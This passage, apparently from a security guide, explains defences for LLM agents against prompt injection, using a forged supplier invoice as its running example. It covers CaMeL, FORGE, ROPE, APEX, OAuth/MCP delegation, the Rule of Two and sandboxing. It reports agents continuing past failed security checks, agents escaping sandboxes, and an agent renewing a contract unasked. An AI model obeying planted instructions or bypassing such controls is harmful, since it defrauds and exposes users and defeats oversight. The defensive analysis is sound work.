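The rule also does not stop the assistant from misleading the employee. A different hidden line could make the assistant report that Harlow has confirmed its new bank details by phone and that the register is out of date. The assistant proposes no payment, so the policy engine has nothing to refuse. If the employee believes the summary and updates the register by hand, the policy engine will approve next month's payment to the attacker. A rule about tool calls cannot establish whether a summary is true, though a separate check on register changes would help.

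### Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

A developer can also design the agent so that a planted instruction has less influence over what it does. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so all six of their designs limit the tasks an agent can do.

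The most restrictive design is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. A customer-service chatbot might have three actions, one of which fetches a link to the customer's last order. In the plan-then-execute design, the model lists all its tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send the email. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

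The map-reduce design suits a task like collecting the month's invoices from a folder. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no for whether it is an invoice, and another component emails the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker can at most get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending a real one. Context minimisation addresses attacks by the user. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer.

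The two remaining designs are more flexible. In the first, the dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a name such as $VAR$. The privileged model can then direct a message to $VAR$ without reading the address. In the second design, code-then-execute, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, which can include conditions and loops.

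### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known system of the code-then-execute type. For the Harlow invoice, it would begin by giving the privileged model only the employee's request and the descriptions of the available tools. The model might write a plan like this:

```
email  = search_mail("Harlow Packaging October invoice")
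claim  = quarantined_model("Extract order number and amount", email)
order  = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
record = look_up_supplier("Harlow Packaging")
if claim.amount == order.amount:
    start_payment(record.account, order.amount)
```

A purpose-built interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan line by line. It fetches the email and passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns an order number and an amount. The privileged model never receives the email or the extracted values. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable.

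That still leaves the attacker some influence. A planted line could supply the number of a different order, and the assistant might pay the wrong one. It could also supply an amount that doesn't match, which would stop the payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this second kind of influence branch steering, because the attacker chooses among paths already in the plan but cannot add a new one.

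CaMeL's other main component deals with altered values. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and carries the tags through each calculation. Before each tool call, it runs policies, which are short Python functions that check the arguments and their tags. If the privileged model's plan had mistakenly taken the bank account number from the email, the number would carry the email's tag and a policy could refuse the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus*, by Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), models this behaviour mathematically. In its example, the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email, and the address remains marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it.

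Peters-Gill and colleagues report a finding by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track a dependency that runs through a condition. Suppose a plan sets "urgent" to false and changes it to true only if the email contains a certain phrase. When the phrase is absent, the program skips that branch, and "urgent" keeps its trusted label even though its value depended on the email. CaMeL also retries failed plans, and the pattern of failures can reveal information about data that the policies were supposed to protect. Schneider's argument gives reason to expect such problems, since a tracker that watches one run can only approximate a check that one value had no influence on another.

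Writing the plan as a program also lets other software check the whole plan before it runs, rather than one step at a time. CaMeLoT adds such a check using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work in which one agent delegates tasks to four specialists. Across 112 tasks and five models, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran it without data policies, so the loss comes entirely from fixing the plan in advance.

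Most failures happened because a task needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its plan. In other cases, a specialist agent had no data for the requested date and returned data for a nearby date, which the rest of the plan then used.

Other teams have measured larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on the same benchmark with four models. Undefended agents completed between 65% and 88% of tasks, while agents using CaMeL completed between 18% and 31%.

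Both teams were promoting rival systems and had less reason than CaMeL's designers to make it perform well. Results also depend on how the tools are described. A CaMeL plan has to process a tool's output before any model has read it, so the privileged model needs the output's exact format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and both CaMeL's designers and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it. A test without this information would produce many failures that a day spent documenting the formats could prevent.

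CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the extra work of writing a program for each task, running it in the restricted interpreter, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model for every piece of untrusted text.

### When several agents work together

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

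The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the database text as untrusted, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted output.

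Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction field and a data field. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction, but the agent can use the data only as named variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Averaged over the five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents involved boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, the additional protection lowered task completion by 3.2 points. Attack success without CaMeL varied widely between models, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5, so the newest models had little to gain from CaMeL on these fixed attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding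 that GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger adaptive attacks have had some success against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

### Four systems that check each action

Several research teams have tried to recover the lost tasks by letting the agent plan as it goes and checking each action just before it takes effect. Four systems from 2026 do this with different kinds of rules.

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, keeps a graph of everything that has happened in a run. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow connects it to any later event it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. These three are slightly simplified from the paper:

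```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, earlier), Tainted(earlier).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. FORGE denies any action that sends something outside the organisation, is tainted and carries secret data. A second pair of rules, built the same way, determines which events carry secrets. The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action, records every relevant dependency and has rules that match what the organisation wants.

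In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, a document contained a fake compliance audit with instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. An agent that had only a written instruction not to leak data sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE's rules, no plans left the system, and the agent still completed its legitimate email task every time.

Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on AgentDojo with two sets of rules. The agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a standard information-flow policy, but 62.5% under a policy that made finer use of the graph to approximate the same security goal more closely. The difference in attack success rates was within the normal variation between runs.

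ActGov applies one fixed set of rules to every task and checks the set for mistakes before deployment. Some rules limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs, so its permissions vary by task, while others apply to every task. A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, examples of normal work and records of earlier attacks. A solver called Z3 then searches for any circumstances in which the rules would allow something forbidden by a list of security requirements. If it finds any, the model revises the rules, and an administrator approves the final set. When the agent runs, software converts each proposed action into a short record with fields such as whether the tool is allowed and where an argument came from. The rules are deterministic, but a language model fills in some of those fields, so the protection depends on that model classifying untrusted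 text correctly.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) restricts where sensitive values can come from. Three origins count as trustworthy: the user's own request and identity, an authenticated source the user has named, and protected records such as a log of completed transactions. Before the task starts, a language model that reads only trusted input chooses which of these origins are acceptable for each sensitive argument. For a Harlow payment, the account number might have to come from the supplier's protected record. Ordinary code then checks that the proposed number appears in full in an accepted source. The agent can change its plan as long as the values pass. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write will never reach an argument protected this way.

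The proof assumes that authentication works and that the protected records stay uncorrupted. ROPE therefore applies the same origin check to any value the agent writes into a record that later serves as a trusted source, which blocks the two-step attack on the supplier register. ROPE would not help if the user told the assistant to follow Harlow's email and an attacker had taken over Harlow's real mailbox.

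*APEX* (2026) also starts with the user's request, which it converts into a contract listing the permitted actions and how each argument must be obtained. For the accounts assistant, the contract might permit one payment, with the account taken from the register and the amount from the order. When the agent proposes a payment, APEX tries to rebuild each argument from records of executed tool calls, and refuses the payment if it cannot. It can also replace an account number in untrusted text with a random marker that no permitted route would carry into a payment. If the marker appears in a payment call, the agent must have taken the number from the untrusted text. The guarantees depend on the contract matching the user's intentions, on accurate records of tool calls and, where several values would satisfy the contract, on a language model picking the right one.

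### How the systems performed

The table shows results for tasks without attacks and for attack attempts. The CaMeL and ActGov rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who used half of each benchmark's attack cases to develop ActGov's rules and the other half for testing. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with 60 tasks in which the agent often has to act on information or instructions from third parties. FORGE's comparison agent had a prompt that repeated the user's request, while the other comparison agents had no defence.

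| System | Benchmark and model | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks succeeding without it | Attacks succeeding with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 30.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| ActGov | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 61.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | 83.7% | 62.5% | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 0.0% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
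| ActGov | AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |

These figures are poor evidence for ranking the systems by security. Undefended GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn had an attack success rate of 11.1% in ActGov's study and 49.6% in ROPE's, so the two teams must have tested it under quite different conditions. ROPE's 0.3% is the more impressive result because it faced the harder test. The systems' effect on ordinary tasks is easier to compare, because the undefended agent completed 28 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks in both studies. ActGov's agent completed 26 and ROPE's completed 22.

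ActGov's advantage probably depends on developing its rules on cases similar to those the agent will face. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 10% of tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn and 77% with no defence. No attack succeeded, but an agent that completes so few tasks would be of little practical use.

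APEX's designers tested it on six benchmarks. Attacks never succeeded on five and succeeded 0.56% of the time on the sixth. The designers also claim high task completion.

The adaptive tests matter more because filters did so badly when Nasr and colleagues attacked them directly. Attacks aimed specifically at APEX had a success rate of zero, whether they planted text through tools, MCP servers or reusable packages of instructions. Ma, Xiao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every detail of ROPE, and used software to optimise the planted text against it. These attacks largely failed, as did attacks that unfolded over many steps. The main evaluation of ActGov contains no adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew its design would probably try to mislead the language model that fills in the records, and the published figures don't show how often that would work.

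The checks are fast, with a median decision time of less than a millisecond in FORGE's customer-service tests. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal. The median task took about 6% longer on AgentDojo, while running time rose by 35% to 104% in the merger-plan test. ROPE adds only one language-model call per task, at the start. ActGov's solver runs only before deployment, but a model still has to do some work during the task to fill in the records. Zhang and colleagues report no timings.

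Enforced rules can also improve an agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated customer service for an airline, where agents have to follow long policies on refunds, baggage and cancellations. All the agents had the policy in their prompts, and their average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% when FORGE also enforced it. In simulated customer service for shops, the rate rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. When a booking is refused with a stated reason, the model has a chance to correct its mistake.

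### Who writes the rules

A policy engine will enforce a bad rule as written. The payment rule is easy to write because the company already keeps a supplier register and people agree on what it is for. Deciding which documents the assistant may quote to which supplier would take far longer. Peters-Gill and colleagues left CaMeL's data policies out of their tests partly because any selection would have been arbitrary and would have determined the results, but a company that installs such a system has to choose its policies.

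Language models can draft rules from an existing written policy, and FORGE includes a tool for this. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the draft may omit a condition, misstate one or add a rule the policy doesn't support. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. The quality of the drafting model makes a large difference. Three models wrote rules from the same examples in a test of ActGov without its human review. All three sets kept attack success below 1%, but the agent completed 53% of tasks under the best set and 28% under the most restrictive.

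Formal verification with Z3 can prove that ActGov's rules never violate the listed security requirements, but it cannot detect a missing requirement. If the company forgot that the assistant can edit supplier records, the proof would succeed and the two-step attack would still work.

ROPE and APEX reduce the work of writing rules by having a model derive them for each task from the user's request. Planted text cannot influence this step, because the model has not read any yet. But the model can misread a vague request. "Sort out the Harlow invoice" might or might not authorise a payment, and the system has to decide before it knows what the invoice contains.

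### When the next step depends on outside text

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to settle the Harlow account on the terms in the supplier's letter, which are half the money now and the rest after a replacement delivery. The assistant cannot plan the payments until it reads the letter, and an attacker could forge such a letter.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, AgentPI, uses five kinds of task like this, including following a configuration file and following a conditional instruction. Defences that isolate or reject outside text tend to fail on such tasks. CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn is the most extreme example, though it comes from a rival's adaptation.

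ROPE handles such tasks better because it restricts only sensitive values, not the order of steps. The assistant could read the letter, find that it needs to check the delivery record, and carry on, as long as the money goes to the registered account. Across four models on AgentDyn, ROPE kept up to 84% of the task completion of undefended agents, and attacks succeeded between 0.2% and 0.3% of the time.

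Checking where a value came from cannot determine whether the letter's proposal is reasonable. A forged letter could ask for early payment to the correct account, and every protected value would pass the check. *APEX* explicitly excludes cases where the user has authorised both the action and its source but the result is still harmful, such as a reply whose content the attacker controls. Ma, Xiao and colleagues also exclude attacks that mislead the user through the agent's answer. The false summary about Harlow's bank details falls under both exclusions.

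### Other routes after a refusal

When an agent's payment call fails, the agent may look for another way to finish the task, even if no attacker encourages it to. The accounts assistant might try a bulk-payment tool, or forward the invoice to a colleague who can pay it by hand. The payment rule covers the bulk-payment tool only if it applies to every tool that moves money, and it doesn't cover forwarding the invoice.

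Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied what agents do when a protective step fails, such as when the service that scans files for sensitive data before upload stops responding. They tested seven models on file changes, uploads and database queries. When the fault hit a protective step, the agent went ahead without the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally. When faults hit random places, it did so in 9 of 247. In 39 of those 50 cases the agent also completed its task, so anyone checking only the result would have recorded a success.

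Telling the agent about the problem did not reliably fix it. In 68 runs of a further experiment, agents received genuine notice that a security check had failed and still planned to continue without it. The team then built ARGUS, a system that checks the required conditions immediately before each sensitive action, whichever tool the agent uses. Agents without enforcement committed 97 violations in 288 runs, and agents under ARGUS committed none in 576.

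Unlike a broken scanner, a policy refusal usually comes with a reason, so the 41 in 249 figure is not an estimate of how often agents try to get round a rule. The more general result from ARGUS is that a check on the upload itself still works when the agent abandons an approved procedure for a route nobody anticipated, whereas a check inside that procedure fails.

After a refusal, if the agent has used one of the planted markers, APEX hands the remaining work to a fresh agent with a cleaned record of the task, because the original agent's context window still contains the attacker's text. If the same conflict recurs, APEX ends the task.

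### Use in mainstream products

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification resembles these designs in some respects, and a company could use it to enforce the payment rule today. But labeling the sensitivity of a whole session is less precise than tracking the origin of each account number, and would overblock in the same way as the simple payroll rule.

Adding a monitor to an existing agent is easier than rebuilding the agent around CaMeL, which replaces the usual agent loop with a program. Palumbo and colleagues attached FORGE to the Copilot Chat agent in Microsoft's code editor and required a security scan before the agent could publish code. They also used it to control what information agents in OpenClaw, an agent framework, could share with each other. Each framework needs its own connecting code, and FORGE's guarantee holds only if that code covers every way the agent can act. The published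 results for all four systems come from their own designers, who tested them on benchmarks and in case studies.

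## What should an agent be allowed to do, and on whose authority?

FORGE, ROPE and similar systems judge each action as the agent proposes it, so their rules cover only actions that somebody anticipated. An agent's credentials set an outer limit that requires less foresight. If the accounts assistant's credentials don't allow it to release payments, a forged invoice can't make it release one, even by a route nobody thought of. That limit depends largely on whose access the assistant uses.

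### Three ways to hold access

The quickest arrangement is to let the assistant use an employee's own login. Suppose Priya, an accounts clerk, starts it on her laptop. The finance system, the file server and the mail server all treat its requests as hers. Her login can also open the payroll folder, because she covers payroll in August. An instruction planted in the Harlow invoice could therefore make the assistant open that folder, even though paying Harlow doesn't require it.

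*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on supercomputers, where an agent inherits the access of the researcher who launches it. If the researcher works on three projects, the agent can read all three datasets. A hijacked agent passes the login check because its credentials are real, and the file check because the researcher is allowed to read those files.

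The second arrangement is a shared service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. It needs enough access for every employee who uses the assistant, and it often has more. *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (RK, 2026), an opinion article in VentureBeat, attributes the excess to developers who use a key with broad access because it is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, then keep the same key in production. RK gives no figures for how often this happens.

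A service account can also let employees exceed their own permissions. A trainee who is not allowed to start payments could ask the assistant to start one, and the finance system would check only the service account's rights. The assistant would then be a confused deputy that employees, as well as outsiders, could misuse.

In the third arrangement, the assistant has its own identity, and Priya gives it part of her access for one task. The finance system receives both names and can limit the assistant to actions that Priya is allowed to take and that the task requires.

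| How the assistant holds access | What it could reach if hijacked | What the log would show for a forged payment |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's own login | Everything Priya can open, including payroll and her personal mailbox | Priya started a payment |
| Shared service account | Everything any user of the assistant might need, at any hour | The service account started a payment, with no employee named |
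| Own identity with delegated rights | Supplier mailbox, invoice records and payment preparation, until the access expires | The assistant prepared a payment for Priya during the Harlow task |

With the first kind of log, an investigator could not tell whether the assistant had been hijacked or the clerk was dishonest. With the second, the investigator would know that the assistant made the payment but would need other records to find out who had asked for it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, advises against long-lived or shared credentials for agents and recommends audit records that connect the person who started the work to the agent, task, action and result.

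### How delegated access works

Delegation usually relies on OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give an application part of their access to another service without sharing a password. *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), sets out how agents should use OAuth to reach MCP servers over the web. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, so these rules affect many agents.

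Suppose the finance system has an MCP server that the assistant has never used. The assistant's first request carries no credential, so the server refuses it and points to the company's authorisation server, which logs employees in and issues tokens. A token is a string of data that gives whoever presents it certain access. The refusal should also name the required scope, a label for a kind of access such as reading invoices.

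The assistant identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens a browser window, where Priya logs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends back a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges for a token. To stop a thief from redeeming the code, the assistant generates a secret at the start and sends only a hash of it, which nobody can practically reverse. It must send the secret itself when it exchanges the code.

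The July version adds a check on who issued the code. If the response names its issuer, the assistant must check that the name matches the authorisation server it meant to use. The release candidate announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), says this takes little effort and defends against mix-up attacks, in which someone who controls one authorisation server tricks the agent into sending it a code issued by a legitimate server. Agents are more exposed to this than most applications because one agent may deal with many servers.

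A simplified token for the Harlow task might contain these fields:

```
issuer:       login.company.example
user:         priya
agent:        accounts-assistant
audience:     finance-server
scope:        invoices:read payments:prepare
expires:      14:35
```

The audience is the one server that should accept the token. The assistant has to name that server when it requests the token, and the server has to reject any token meant for a different server. Otherwise, a malicious connector that received a token from the assistant could present it to the finance server and act on Priya's behalf.

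If the finance server needs to contact the bank's system, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to obtain a separate token for the bank and forbids it from passing on the one it received. Forwarding a token risks theft, and the protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that it could also cause the bank's log to attribute a request to someone other than the server that sent it.

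The example token lets the assistant prepare a payment but not release it. If the assistant tries to release one, the finance server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The assistant can then ask Priya to approve a new token. This is called step-up authorisation in MCP. It lets the assistant start with little access and gain more only when an operation needs it, and the server can log each request for more.

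OpenAI's guide describes a further step, token exchange, that ties access to a particular task. When Priya assigns the Harlow invoice, the company's system issues a task token that records her identity, the program running the agent and the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each valid briefly for one resource and one action. One might let the assistant read Harlow's invoices for five minutes, and another might let it prepare a single payment. The company can refuse an exchange before the assistant reaches the finance system.

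### Gaps in the MCP rules

Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the authorisation rules don't apply to servers that run as local programs and communicate directly with the agent. These servers take their credentials from the machine's environment, so a developer can store a permanent, all-purpose key there and still comply with the specification. Short-lived tokens are recommended but not required, and binding a token to one audience works only if the authorisation server supports it.

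The procedure for choosing scopes can also undermine least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its current task needs. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that the assistant request every scope the finance server lists if the server's first refusal doesn't name one. Its reasoning is that a general-purpose agent rarely knows enough to choose, while the authorisation server and the user can narrow the request. It also warns server developers not to list every possible scope, since a thief who steals a broad token can use it on unrelated tools and data.

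Access tends to widen during a long task. At each step-up, the assistant should request its earlier scopes along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need again. By late afternoon, its token may cover everything it has needed since the morning. An authorisation server can also issue a refresh token, which lets the assistant obtain new access tokens without asking Priya. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, considers refresh tokens important for agents that keep working long after the user has left. With a refresh token, the assistant's access may continue after a five-minute access token expires.

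Identifying the agent is harder than identifying Priya. An assistant can identify itself with a web address that links to a description of the software. The address shows who publishes the software, but it doesn't prove which program on Priya's laptop is making the request. A malicious program could give the real assistant's address, and Priya would see the real assistant's name on the approval page. The MCP rules require authorisation servers to show where the authorisation code will be sent, and recommend an extra warning when it will go only to a program on the user's own machine.

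### Why a valid token does not show intent

Priya approves the assistant's access once, when the authorisation server issues the token. Dissanayaka (2026), an identity specialist at the software company WSO2, points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the agent may still be acting on that approval hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. Dissanayaka argues that OAuth does not check whether the user still wants an action. Some other part of the system has to do that.

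The Harlow token's scope allows the assistant to prepare payments, and a payment to the attacker's account is the same kind of operation as a payment to Harlow. The finance server can check that the token is genuine, current and meant for that server, but the forged payment will pass all of these checks.

An agent can also do something nobody intended without an attacker being involved. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The company may permit both the vendor and the amount, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. An employee would probably recognise this and ask a manager, and conventional payment software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals.

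A narrower token helps to some extent. A credential limited to one payment of £4,180 against one order couldn't be used to renew a subscription, but it would still allow a payment of that amount to the wrong account unless it also specified the payee. A credential that specific would serve the same purpose as the per-action rules that ROPE and APEX derive from the user's request.

Li and colleagues look for signs of intent in what the agent does. Their system, AEGIS, derives limits from the agent's task, such as which folders it may read, which addresses it may contact and how much data it may send. It then checks the operating system's records of the agent's activity against these limits. In their tests, the limits alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding a list of known attack patterns raised this to 100%. The tests covered only four classes of attack, which the team built itself, so the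 100% may not hold for other attacks.

### Work on standards for agent identity

Specialists disagree about how much of this needs new standards. Tabata thinks established OAuth practice applies very well to agents, and that the July changes to MCP clarify ideas companies have used for years. Dissanayaka agrees that most of the mechanism is ordinary OAuth, but sees step-up authorization as a procedure for people who click buttons, stretched to cover a program that acts on its own. Both positions are reasonable, because Tabata is mainly concerned with who issued a token and for which server, while Dissanayaka questions whether the user wanted the action.

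In February 2026, the US agency NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked for comments by 2 April on how agents differ from other software, the standards that organisations already use, and how to identify, authorise and audit agents (NIST, 2026). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. Companies can't yet build to the paper as a standard, because it sets out questions and proposed work.

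*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* is also circulating as an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth. OpenAI's guide cites it but notes that it is one group's work in progress, not a standard. MCP has moved faster on one feature that matters to large companies. According to Descope, which sells identity software, MCP's July version made Enterprise-Managed Authorization an official extension, which gives a company's own login provider a role in governing access to MCP servers.

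### The lethal trifecta

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in the content, fetch the private data and send it out. In Willison's example, an email tells an assistant that its owner wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a new address and then deleted from his inbox.

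A single tool can supply all three. GitHub's MCP server could read issues, which anyone can post on a public project, and could also read a user's private code. It could then publish that code by proposing a change to the public project.

Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data left by. But a user who connects one company's email tool to another company's database creates a combination that neither vendor can fix. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination entirely.

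The accounts assistant has all three. It reads supplier emails, holds invoice records and can send email. Removing its email tool would not stop it from leaking data, because a bank transfer usually carries a short reference that the recipient can read, and a payment to an attacker's account could include data there. Any tool that can load an image or open a link can also send data out.

### The Rule of Two

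The trifecta describes data theft, but a forged invoice is an attempt to steal money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which draws on Willison's post and a similar policy for the Chromium browser, covers both. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
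- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a database record or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta advises supervising the agent, either by having a person approve its actions or by validating them in some other reliable way.

The accounts assistant has all three properties, and the company could remove any one of them. The assistant could stop reading email and accept invoices only through a portar where suppliers log in, which would block the stranger posing as Harlow but not someone who had stolen Harlow's login. It could lose its access to the finance system and answer only general enquiries, but then it couldn't match an invoice with an order. Or it could read the email, check the order and prepare a payment for Priya to release. This third version keeps most of the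 useful work and resembles Meta's travel assistant, which asks the user to confirm every booking and deposit.

Splitting the work between sessions gives less protection than it seems to. If one session summarises Harlow's email and a fresh session pays from the summary, the summary can carry the planted line into the second session, as in the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between CaMeL agents. Meta allows an agent to switch properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose all outside communication before it opens internal systems. The switch must be one-way and must break the path from the untrusted text to the harmful action.

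The rule also depends on how a company applies its terms. In Meta's email example, an agent may send new messages to trusted recipients without approval. Harlow is a trusted recipient for most purposes, but not for another supplier's prices. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in its answers, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

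### Tasks that need all three

Many of the tasks people most want to give agents break the Rule of Two. A customer-support agent has to read a stranger's message, look up the account and reply. A recruiter's assistant reads CVs, compares them with confidential salary bands and writes to candidates. An SC Media article by an author at the security company Sophos argues that agents break the rule because useful work requires it, not because they are misconfigured, and reports that pilot projects have failed because companies restricted their agents too much.

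The Sophos article advises companies to assume that an attacker will eventually control the model's output, and to limit the damage with controls outside the model. Security teams made a similar change a decade ago, when they stopped expecting to block all malicious software and began dividing networks so that one infected machine could not reach everything. Sophos sells such protection, but the advice is consistent with the results Nasr and colleagues obtained against filters. The article also acknowledges that the best-known examples of this threat are still research demonstrations.

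For tasks that need all three properties, OpenAI suggests asking what the worst action is that the agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. A support agent that drafts replies for approval can't send a harmful message by itself. But it has already read the customer's file, and approving the reply doesn't prevent the data from leaking in other ways. The company would need to restrict what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

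### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a boundary around a running program that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. The operating system or a separate container enforces the boundary, so an attacker can't remove it just by planting an instruction that the model follows. Suppose a developer has given the accounts assistant a tool that runs any command, which is far more than it needs. If the assistant were hijacked, it could search Priya's laptop for saved passwords, but inside a sandbox the same command would find only the invoice folder.

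Many agent products include sandboxes but leave them off by default. According to SC Media, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have to switch its sandbox on. OpenClaw can optionally run its tools in a separate container for each session, but according to its documentation, the container is not a perfect security boundary. SC Media also reports that agents have escaped from sandboxes several times, sometimes because they could not finish a task inside. It recommends running agents on remote machines where possible, because these are more strongly separated from the user's files.

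MCP servers that run on the user's computer need particular care because they normally have the same privileges as the application that starts them. The protocol's guidance recommends running them in a sandbox with minimal access. If an application offers one-click installation of these servers, it must show the user the exact command it will run and ask for approval.

A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing tools it legitimately needs. The accounts assistant must be able to reach the finance server, so the forged payment would travel over a permitted connection. A related danger is that the agent exposes its credentials, and what SC Media calls credential isolation helps by keeping them out of its reach. The assistant requests an invoice without holding a password, and a separate process adds the password from a secure store.

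If that process forwards requests to any address, a hijacked assistant could make it send the password to the attacker's server. A sealed tool prevents this by fixing the address and format of the request, so the assistant chooses only the tool and a few values, such as an invoice number. The Sophos author could not find any project that fully provides sealed tools. Even a sealed payment tool would pay the wrong account if the assistant supplied it and nothing checked it.

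### Egress control

Egress control limits which outside addresses a system can send data to. A network proxy could let the accounts assistant connect only to the finance server, the mail server and the model provider. If the assistant followed a planted instruction to upload the invoice folder to an unknown site, the proxy would block the connection, even though the assistant had permission to read the folder.

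Agents that browse the web need a looser rule, but a web address can carry information to an attacker. An attacker can tell an agent to open a page on the attacker's site and add a customer's name to the end of the address. Opening the page records the name in the site's log, whatever the page displays. Meta proposes that its travel assistant open only addresses that came from trusted sources and refuse any that it constructed itself.

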